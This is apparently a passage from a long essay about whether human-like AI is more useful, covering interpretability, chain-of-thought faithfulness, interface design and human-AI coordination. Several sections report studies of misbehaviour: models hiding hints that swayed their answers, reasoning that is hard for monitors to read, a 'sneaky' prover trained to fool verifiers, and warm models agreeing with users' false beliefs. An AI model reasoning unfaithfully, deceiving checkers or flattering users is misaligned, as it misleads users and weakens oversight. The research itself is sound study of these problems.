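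2. Label the features. For addition, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" makes a regular grid of dots, and one for "the sum is near 92" makes a diagonal band.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature pushes on later features and on the answer, and drop the weak links. This leaves a diagram of the steps.
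4. Go back to the original model, suppress or swap some features, and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

The most convincing test of the addition features used a journal citation rather than an explicit sum. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, or 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. That is what should happen if the model uses these features to add, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

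The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The stand-in also imitates the model imperfectly. So the addition example shows that a model's explanation can differ from the process that produced its answer, but not how often this happens.

In their account, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add through a separate process that rewarded it for getting the next word right, so nothing forced its explanations to match how it adds.

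The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only needs the sum, and the explanation is still a good lesson for a child who asks how to add. But the mismatch does matter to someone who wants to know when to trust the model. Carrying works as well for twenty digits as for two, so a user who believed the explanation would expect the model to be as reliable with long numbers as with short ones. A rough estimate combined with a memorised table may not work as well for long numbers.

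### People also get their own reasons wrong

It would be unfair to hold this against machines without asking how well people explain themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They collected experiments in which something demonstrably changed people's behaviour, but the people couldn't say what had caused the change, or even that their behaviour had changed.

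In one of these experiments, Bem and McConnell studied people who had written an essay against their own opinion and believed they had freely chosen to write it. People in this situation typically move towards the view they argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants reported their new opinion as the one they had held all along, while people in a control group remembered their old opinions accurately.

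Nisbett and Wilson noticed that people can easily explain some of their mental processes but not others. Asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name, most can only say that it just came to them. Asked why they like somebody, they answer at once. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people produce these ready answers by using general theories about what causes what to pick a plausible cause. The answers are right when the real cause is both easy to notice and plausible, but on this view even a correct report is a good guess about oneself. The model's account of its addition fits this description fairly well, since carrying the 1 is by far the most plausible explanation for 95.

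Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. They also argued that a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's own experiments showed that people had some access to these processes. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because psychologists cited it constantly but no research programme had carried on its work. Their own experiments give Nisbett and Wilson some support. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Many didn't notice the switch and explained why they had picked the face they had in fact rejected.

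So people communicate and work together without reliably faithful explanations. That weakens any version of the argument that requires a machine to explain itself faithfully to be useful. But when a woman guesses why she bought a car, she is often about right, because she has spent her life among people with brains like hers. A language model lacks that advantage, because its theories about itself also come from people, who are a poor guide to how it adds.

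### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer. Many newer models write a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before they answer. This text can help produce the answer, as working on scrap paper does, so it is more likely to be faithful than an explanation made up afterwards.

The best-known test of whether a model's chain of thought is faithful comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the design and repeats it with other models. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. The hint might be the user's opinion or something in the data attached to the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint has probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should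 mention that. Anthropic's study used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones.

Young tested twelve models whose weights anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29 percent of those given with a hint. The models' rates of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, so the low figures for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 don't apply to every model. The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

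The exact rates should be treated with caution, though, because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword count also showed acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the information, but the reason may simply be that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

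Planted hints are artificial, but chains of thought can be unfaithful without them too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions by checking whether a model's answers contradict each other. Suppose a model answers yes when asked if one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, with a sensible-looking argument each time. The two arguments can't both be what settled the answers, so something else probably did, perhaps a bias towards "yes". Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests, but still weren't entirely faithful.

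An unfaithful chain of thought can still be informative. For example, an accountant who reads "I'll assume the missing invoice was paid" can catch the bad assumption even if the rest of the chain is inaccurate. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that in almost every setting it studied, people or programs looking for misbehaviour did substantially better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and answers. Developers can't count on this benefit in future models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

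### When the working becomes hard to read

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. A model trained this way has no particular incentive to keep its reasoning readable, and some models don't. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that DeepSeek-R1 and some others often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then return to coherent prose for the answer. He tested fourteen models on graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models, and all of those except the Claude models did this at least sometimes.

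It isn't clear whether the strange text helps the models. Accuracy fell sharply when Jose gave models only the legible parts of their own reasoning, which suggests that they were using the rest. But when he sampled many answers to the same question, those with illegible reasoning were no more likely to be right. He guesses that this training produces illegible reasoning that means something to the model but may work no better than plain English. The finding for DeepSeek-R1 is also in some doubt. In the discussion of *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a note on running Jose's code through a different provider, another researcher reports difficulty reproducing it.

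Training methods also seem to affect whether a model's written reasoning makes sense. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, small models trained on mathematics in several ways reached high accuracy while writing nonsense in their reasoning, especially when the training made them choose their words more randomly.

A reasoning chain can be written in good English and still be hard to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this with 84,396 chains from twelve models. They showed weaker models progressively more of a chain, starting with the first few percent, and recorded how often the weaker models could get the right answer from there. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems, but its chains ranked eleventh out of twelve for helpfulness to the weaker models. Across all twelve models,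 accuracy and helpfulness had a correlation of −0.39. This is only a tendency, and Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. The readers were also small language models, and people may have trouble at different points.

Some developers have built models that reason without writing out their reasoning. An ordinary language model produces a word at each step and uses it as input for the next. A latent reasoning model uses its internal vector as the next input instead. A vector can carry far more information than a word, but nobody can read it directly.

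Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read the vectors anyway in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026). They studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, each with six internal steps before the answer. On logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer when all six steps were cut out, so those steps can't have contributed much. On arithmetic problems, the steps did matter. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten words or numbers closest to each internal vector and looked for the expected working in the right order. The top entry was 30 at one step, 40 at a later one and 70 at the end. These are the minutes for the crosswords, the minutes for the sudokus and the total, in the order a schoolchild would work them out.

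They could find complete working like this in 65 to 93 percent of the correct answers, depending on the model, but less often in wrong ones. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The models were small and had learned from written solutions, and Coconut's training replaced the written steps with internal ones, one at a time. It isn't so surprising, then, that the internal steps still looked like the written ones. A large model that had developed its own way of reasoning in vectors would be a much harder test.

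*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) says it is an open question whether the leading models will stop reasoning in words. Putting each step into words discards a massive amount of information, which is a reason to stop. But models learn to reason in language early in their training, and changing that would probably take a lot more training. The trade publication Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra already repeats some of its processing internally in a way that makes its reasoning harder to read, but OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention such a design.

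### Words inside the model

There is also evidence that models reason partly in concepts they can put into words, even when they write nothing down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), another Anthropic study, presents this evidence and builds on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain does most of its processing in parallel and outside awareness, and only a little of it reaches a shared "workspace" that many other processes can read. The contents of this workspace are what people can report and reason about deliberately.

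To look for something similar in Claude models, the researchers invented a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts to find patterns that make a word like "spider" more likely in general, not just in one particular sentence. The researchers can then stop the model halfway through its processing and list the words whose patterns are strongest.

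One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and "spider" was on the list partway through the computation, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, the model answered 6. In 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

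These patterns make up only a small part of the model's internal activity, never more than a tenth of its variation. To test how much that part matters, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into the part the lens could read, about 6 or 7 percent of the whole, and the rest. They asked the model to think of a sport, for example, and swapped in another just before it answered. Swapping only the part the lens could read put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped only the rest.

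Another experiment shows what the wordy part is for. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never mentioned Spanish, and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Request | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
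| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The model evidently uses some other mechanism to continue writing in Spanish, and needs the concept in the workspace only to talk about it or reason from it. When the researchers suppressed the workspace more broadly, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero.

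This may explain the model's strange account of how it added 36 and 59. If the model adds by an automatic process, like the one that keeps it writing in Spanish, it may be unable to report that process and so give the textbook method instead. People seem to have the same limitation. Nisbett and Wilson quote the psychologist George Miller, who wrote in 1962 that what appears in consciousness is "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking". This explanation of the model's account is a guess, because the two studies used different models, and Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps worked poorly for small numbers.

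For longer sums, the model can go through the same intermediate results as a person, in the same order. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing any working, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Each step might still rely on a trick like the one for 36 + 59, so the model could resemble a person in its sequence of steps but not in how it does each one.

In the experiments, suppressing the workspace hurt the model's performance on mathematical word problems much less when it wrote out a chain of thought than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in its workspace. If so, writing the steps is part of the reasoning, even if the text leaves out some of the causes of the answer.

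These findings are weaker evidence that models think in words than they may appear. The lens can detect only words, and it misses concepts whose names the model splits into several pieces. In a wider test with sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps of ordinary strength worked in only 76 of 192 cases. Anthropic was also studying its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

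Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two outside neuroscientists who work on the theory, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the team's report evolved partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the workspace comes with any experience. This hardly matters for the argument about useful AI, since a user can read "spider" off the list whether or not the model experiences anything.

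### Explanations made for checking

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe the thinking that led to the answer. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out the wrong turns and lucky guesses its author made along the way. Other mathematicians don't mind, because they want an argument they can check.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to train models to give such explanations. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), they worked with school mathematics problems and found that training a model only to get the right answers can make its solutions harder to follow. Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier:

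1. Train the verifier to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. Train the verifier again on the new solutions, and repeat.

In Carmen's puzzles, a sneaky prover might write that 5 × 8 is 45 and get a total of 75. Once the verifier has learned to check multiplication, the prover has to make errors that are harder to spot. The verifier then becomes stricter, so a helpful prover does best by writing out each step plainly enough for a weak reader to confirm.

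During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers also gave solutions to people who had limited time to check them. As training went on, these people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. So learning to write for a small model also made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to check. But the sneaky prover's results show that a clear and convincing explanation can be wrong, and that skill at explaining can make a wrong answer more convincing.

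A prover that has to be both right and easy to check ends up less accurate than one that only has to be right. Later researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by using two models. The first solves the problem and isn't changed, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. The second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The paper reports that the solutions became easier to follow, but this is only a qualitative judgment, and proper tests with human readers are left for future work.

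If the approach works more widely, it would count against the premise that communication requires shared ways of reasoning. The translator would need human concepts, but the solver could reason in ways foreign to people, as long as the translator could turn the result into steps that people can check.

A translated argument isn't enough for every purpose, however. Lucie, whose bank turned down her mortgage because of a program's score, wants to know what counted against her. The bank could give her a sound argument that people with her debts are a poor risk. But if the program actually lowered her score because of her postcode, she could pay off every debt and still get the same score next year.

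## Does a human manner make a machine easier to use?

A language model can sound like a person while adding numbers in a way that no person does, so designers can vary a machine's manner fairly independently of everything else. A human manner can include taking requests in ordinary language, having a name and a personality, and expressing feelings such as sympathy. A machine can do the first without the others.

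### Treating computers as people

The main argument for a human manner is that people need no training for it, because they have been talking to each other since childhood. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University went further in *The Media Equation* (1996), arguing that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know that computers aren't people.

In one experiment, a computer taught people some facts and tested them. The participants then rated how well the computer had done, using the same computer, a different one, or paper. Those who used the same computer rated it more highly, much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher asks them. The computer had no face or voice, only text on a screen.

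If people are polite to plain text, a designer doesn't have to add a personality to make them behave socially, so their politeness supports a human manner less than it may seem to. It could also make them less likely to tell a machine what it got wrong.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, gives similar advice for today's systems in *Co-Intelligence* (2024). He suggests treating an AI like a person and telling it what kind of person to be, and thinks it is easiest to work with if users imagine an alien person instead of a machine. This helps because a language model, unlike most software, can give different answers to the same question, and often does better if the user explains what the answer is for. People who treat it as a new colleague explain the job and ask for a second draft, instead of typing three keywords as they would into a search box. The word "alien" is a useful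 warning that the model may fail at things a person would find easy, such as counting the lines of a sonnet it has just written.

But this advice is about how the user should talk. The chatbot could make good use of a long explanation and still reply in a terse, impersonal style.

### Sliders or assistants

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, doubted that conversation between people was a good model for using computers. He preferred "direct manipulation", a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at things on a screen, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can easily undo it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two debates on this between Shneiderman and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who builds software agents, programs that learn a user's preferences and act on the user's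 behalf.

One of Shneiderman's examples was FilmFinder, a display of 1,500 films as coloured dots, with the year on one axis and popularity on the other. Users move sliders to remove films that are too long or too old, and the titles appear once fewer than 25 are left. Another display showed 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The researchers noticed odd lines of dots and suspected a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found drug busts, in which a group of youths had come in on the same day, in the same county and on the same charge. Shneiderman argued that nobody could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in a display. The argument is weaker now that a user can ask a language model to look for anything unusual, but the user still has to think to ask.

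He also objected to human-like interfaces because he thought they mislead designers, deceive users, make them more anxious and leave them with less control. His main objection was that they let people blame the machine for what its programmers or operators did. He pointed to failed products, including chatty automated bank tellers, Microsoft's Bob and several programs that took database queries in English, and concluded that social interfaces weren't the future of computing. This forecast was wrong, since hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots. The failed products were also poor evidence, because the software of the time understood very little of what people typed.

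Maes replied that people have too much to do and too little training to control everything themselves, and that the web was changing too fast for anyone to lay it all out on a screen. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she would rather have somebody else do it. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods by haggling with other agents. Its owner could tell it to sell a U2 album within two months, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9 and drop the price only near the end.

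That is delegation with hardly any human manner, because the order consists of two prices, a deadline and a rule. Maes said that most agents had no personality and didn't use natural language, and that the most successful ones so far were nearly invisible. So the two debaters largely agreed about manner, and they both thought users have to be able to understand and overrule an agent. They disagreed about how much people should delegate. Maes chose tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page, while Shneiderman was also thinking about cockpits and nuclear control rooms.

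At the second debate, a colleague photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. Almost all of the pictures were unusable because the camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre, usually a poster behind the speakers, and the photographer didn't know this. A sharp preview of what the camera was focusing on might have saved the pictures, but a friendly voice would not have.

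### A crooked photo and a trip to Lisbon

Whether words or sliders work better depends on the task. A photographer may see that the horizon in her picture slopes, but not that it slopes by 3 degrees. With a slider, she can turn the picture until it looks right. If the picture updates every tenth of a second, she sees 50 versions in five seconds. In a conversation, she would have to send 50 messages such as "a touch less" to see as many.

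Verbal instructions work better when the user can name the goal. A program that can find the horizon could carry out "make the horizon level" in one step. But if the user wants a slight tilt because it makes the waves look bigger, she can only tell when the picture is right by looking at it.

Now she wants to take her father to Lisbon for five days in May. They can spend £900, they don't want to fly before nine, and he can't manage hills. With 30 flights out, 30 flights back and 200 hotels, there are 180,000 combinations. Sliders for price and departure time would quickly narrow these down, but few travel sites have one for hills. She can state that condition in a sentence even if no designer thought of it. She also doesn't know that Lisbon is a bad choice for her father, so a good agent would tell her that it is very steep and ask whether a flatter city would do.

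Once the agent has found a dozen hotels, conversation becomes awkward again, because prices and locations are easier to compare in a table or on a map. Maes proposed combining an agent with a visual display for choosing films, with the agent highlighting promising areas of Shneiderman's display. To plan the trip, the photographer needs a machine that can interpret ordinary language and has some information about hills. Claiming a lifelong wish to see Lisbon would not make the machine more useful for booking a hotel.

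### What formal notation rules out

Even a request as simple as "rotate it by 3 degrees" doesn't give the direction. If the program guesses wrong, a 3-degree slope becomes 6 degrees. A box labelled "degrees clockwise" specifies the direction, so the program doesn't have to guess.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1930–2002) thought this kind of strictness was a great advantage. His *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a short essay from the late 1970s, responds to people who found programming languages tiresome and hoped to instruct computers in English or Dutch. They assumed that if the machine did more of the work, people would have less to do. Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is itself work, and that changing the interface can increase the work on both sides.

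He also argued that formal texts only have to obey a few simple rules, and that these rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. He wrote that what people call the naturalness of their own language is the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He claimed that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, though this seems to put too much blame on notation.

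Suppose someone tells a computer to delete "photos and videos more than a year old". She has 800 photos, 300 of them more than a year old, and 200 videos, 50 of them more than a year old. The order has two readings:

| Formal version | Items deleted |
|---|---|
| (photo or video) and older than a year | 350 |
| photo or (video and older than a year) | 850 |

Anyone who writes a query in formal notation has to decide where the brackets go, so that choice is much harder to overlook. Heinlein's lunar programmers type in Loglan for the same reason. But a person using formal notation can still ask clearly for the wrong thing, and most people would never learn to write such a query.

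Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to use as to build. They were very hard to build, but people who can't program now get working software by describing what they want, so he was too pessimistic about using them. His main point has held up better, because the software is still written in a formal language. When a model turns the user's English into code, it chooses where the brackets go, often without telling the user. One remedy is for the program to show how many items it will delete before it deletes them. A user who expected to lose 350 items and sees 850 can then stop it without reading the code.

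### A sympathetic manner and wrong answers

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT found a different drawback in 1966 with ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped words like "my" and "your", and put the pieces into a template. A user who typed "I am unhappy about my job" might get back "How long have you been unhappy about your job?" Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The "ELIZA effect" is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because it talks like a person.

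ELIZA had no information about jobs, so its manner could only mislead people about the program. A language model has plenty of information, and a sympathetic manner can affect its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this with five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, used GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. Then they asked the original and warm versions 1,625 questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

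The warm versions made more mistakes, and the gap depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Extra wrong answers from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

For example, when a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, a warm model may sympathize and agree, while the original model politely explains that it is a sphere.

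On the plain questions, the warmth training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.5. A model that got 10 percent wrong before the training would get about 15 percent wrong afterward, and one that started at 35 percent would rise to about 45 percent. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is well above the average increase on plain questions.

Extra training alone does not seem to have damaged the models. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the fifth got worse on only one of them. The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a curt, neutral style, and the change in their error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. The published evidence is stronger than that in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to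 be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which used only two models for this comparison.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the problem may come from human writing, in which kindness often goes with white lies. A model that learns to sound kind may also learn to tell white lies. If so, human-likeness makes the model more pleasant to talk to but less useful, which is how the softer version of the communication argument can fail.

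The experiment is less informative about human manner in general, since a brusque surgeon is as human as a gentle one. Instructing the models to be warm, without retraining them, had a weaker and less consistent effect. Developers of newer models may have found ways to avoid the trade-off. One proposal is to train on examples of people who disagree kindly but honestly, as good therapists do.

### Trust and checking

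*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compares eight chatbot designs, each combining a human or machine-like photo, name and writing style. People found the fully human design, a chatbot called David, more human than the fully machine-like one. But a design with a human photo and name and machine-like writing scored slightly lower than the fully machine-like one, so the writing mattered most. The choice of design accounted for only 1.6 percent of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed to people.

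Making a chatbot seem more human doesn't necessarily make people trust it or use it more. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) separately varies how a chatbot looks and works and how sociable it is, for example whether it asks friendly follow-up questions. More human-like designs made people see the chatbot as more human, but the effects on engagement and trust differed around the world. A company that tests a chatty assistant in one country therefore can't safely assume the same result in another.

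In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), users chose a chatbot's personality, and they trusted automation more after using the chatbot than before. The paper attributes part of the increase to the chatbot's human-like warmth. A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence for that, because people may come to trust a chatbot simply because they find that it works. The paper also warns that a human-like manner can produce misplaced trust, and recommends that designers make it obvious that the user is talking to a bot.

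Trust makes a machine easier to use in one sense, because a user who trusts it spends less time checking its answers, but this is a benefit only if the answers are good. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and its user checks half of the answers and catches every error among those. About 10 errors get past her. If a warmer version gets 27 wrong, and she likes it so much that she checks only a quarter of the answers, about 20 errors get past her. She now believes twice as many wrong answers, although the chatbot gives only about a third more.

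### China's rules on emotional chatbots

China has started to regulate emotional interaction with human-like AI, under rules from five government agencies that came into force on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation, shows that the rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as comfort or companionship. Customer service, work assistants and teaching software are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

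Providers of the services that are covered have to follow these rules, among others:

- They must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person.
- They must remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must stop when a user asks to leave, and may not keep the conversation going to prevent it.
- They may not flatter users so much that it makes them emotionally dependent and harms their real relationships.
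- They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reads the two-hour reminder as applying only to users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone. The rules don't ban artificial companions outright, and they encourage companion services for elderly people. Fines go up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health. That is very little for a large company, so the authorities' power to shut a service down probably matters more.

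The rules don't limit how often a chatbot may be wrong. They probably wouldn't apply to a warm work assistant at all, even if it agreed with a sad user that the Earth is flat.

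## Do people work better with machines that act as people do?

A nurse who meets a delivery robot in a narrow hospital corridor needs to know which side it will take, and doesn't much care whether it has a friendly voice. They pass safely if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. Keeping right is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone follows it.

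Suppose people in this hospital keep right 90 percent of the time. The robot learned by self-play, practising only with copies of itself as AlphaZero did, and they happened to settle on keeping left. It passes copies of itself safely every time but passes people safely only 10 percent of the time. More practice with copies won't help, because it already has a perfect score with them.

Its designers could change its behaviour in several ways:

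| Robot | Passes its copy safely | Passes people safely |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps left | 100% | 10% |
| Keeps right 90% of the time, as people do | 82% | 82% |
| Always keeps right | 100% | 90% |
| Waits, then takes the side the person leaves free | 0% (both wait) | 100% |

The robot that copies people exactly succeeds 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), which is worse than a robot that always follows their convention. The robot that waits behaves least like people but does best with them, provided it can see their move in time. If everyone in the hospital waited for others to move first, nobody would get down the corridor.

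So it isn't obvious that a machine should act as people do to work well with them. Researchers have studied this mostly with cooperative games, where they can count the points.

### Sharing a kitchen

Self-play has produced chess and Go programs that beat the best human players, but it failed in the corridor. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the machine plans for a perfect opponent and picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the machine assumes a perfect partner and aims for a result worth 8 points to both, but they each get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

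To test this, the researchers built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it, often getting in each other's way. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five different kitchens and trained a program to imitate them. They then trained an agent to score as highly as possible with that program as its partner. Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with either this agent, a self-play agent or an agent that had trained with a population of other agents.

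The agent trained with a model of people scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The self-play agents tended not to adapt to their partners. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited for a person to collect soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept to a particular direction and bumped into people going the other way until the people gave way.

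This is good evidence that a machine works better with people if it expects them to act like people, but much weaker evidence that the machine should act like a person itself. Carroll and colleagues also tried the imitation program as a partner, with a second imitation standing in for the human. The program tended to do better than the self-play agents but worse than the agent trained to work with an imitation.

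The differences were smaller with real people than in these simulations. The researchers suspect this is because people adapt. For example, the self-play agents in one kitchen carried soup out by a fixed route even if someone was standing in it, so people learned to stand somewhere else.

### Good partners that never met a person

The imitation of people was also rather erratic, so it may have helped simply by preparing the agent for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that variety can indeed do much of the work. They trained a cooking agent in three steps:

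1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each agent, one untrained, one half-trained and one fully trained.
3. Train a new agent to score as highly as possible with all 96 of these partners.

Then 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. The new agent delivered more soup with people than either a self-play agent or an agent trained with an imitation of people. The players also preferred it to both, though their preference for it over the imitation-trained agent was only just statistically significant. One player said some partners knew to move around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

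The clumsy training partners made a large difference. In games with a program that imitated people, the new agent and its partner made 10.6 deliveries on average, compared with 4.7 for a version that had trained only with the fully trained agents. Training only with experts apparently doesn't prepare an agent for a partner who hesitates.

The new agent did come to resemble people in one respect. Where there were two pots, people used both about equally, and so did this agent, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It had never observed a person, so it presumably got this habit from having to work with partners who used either pot.

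The comparison put the approach based on human data at a slight disadvantage, however. The program that imitated people had only five recorded games per kitchen to learn from, and the researchers set half of that material aside for testing. A better imitation might have produced a better partner.

Training with varied partners also has a weakness, because the partners all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Agents trained there to score points learn to make onion soup, though in different ways. A person who dislikes onions may reasonably start a tomato soup anyway, and an agent that has only trained with onion cooks will spoil it. To address this, the paper adds training partners whose preferences lose them points. This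 requires the designers to have some idea of what people might prefer, even if the agent never trains on human games.

Later work has mostly refined the idea of variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on conventions chosen to be incompatible. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner. The convention found by plain self-play suited only about half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered, so an agent that knew only that one would often have been in the way. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners. It compared six training methods with 73 players in two kitchens and reports that agents trained with both kinds of variety coordinated best with people.

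### Hints that only a copy understands

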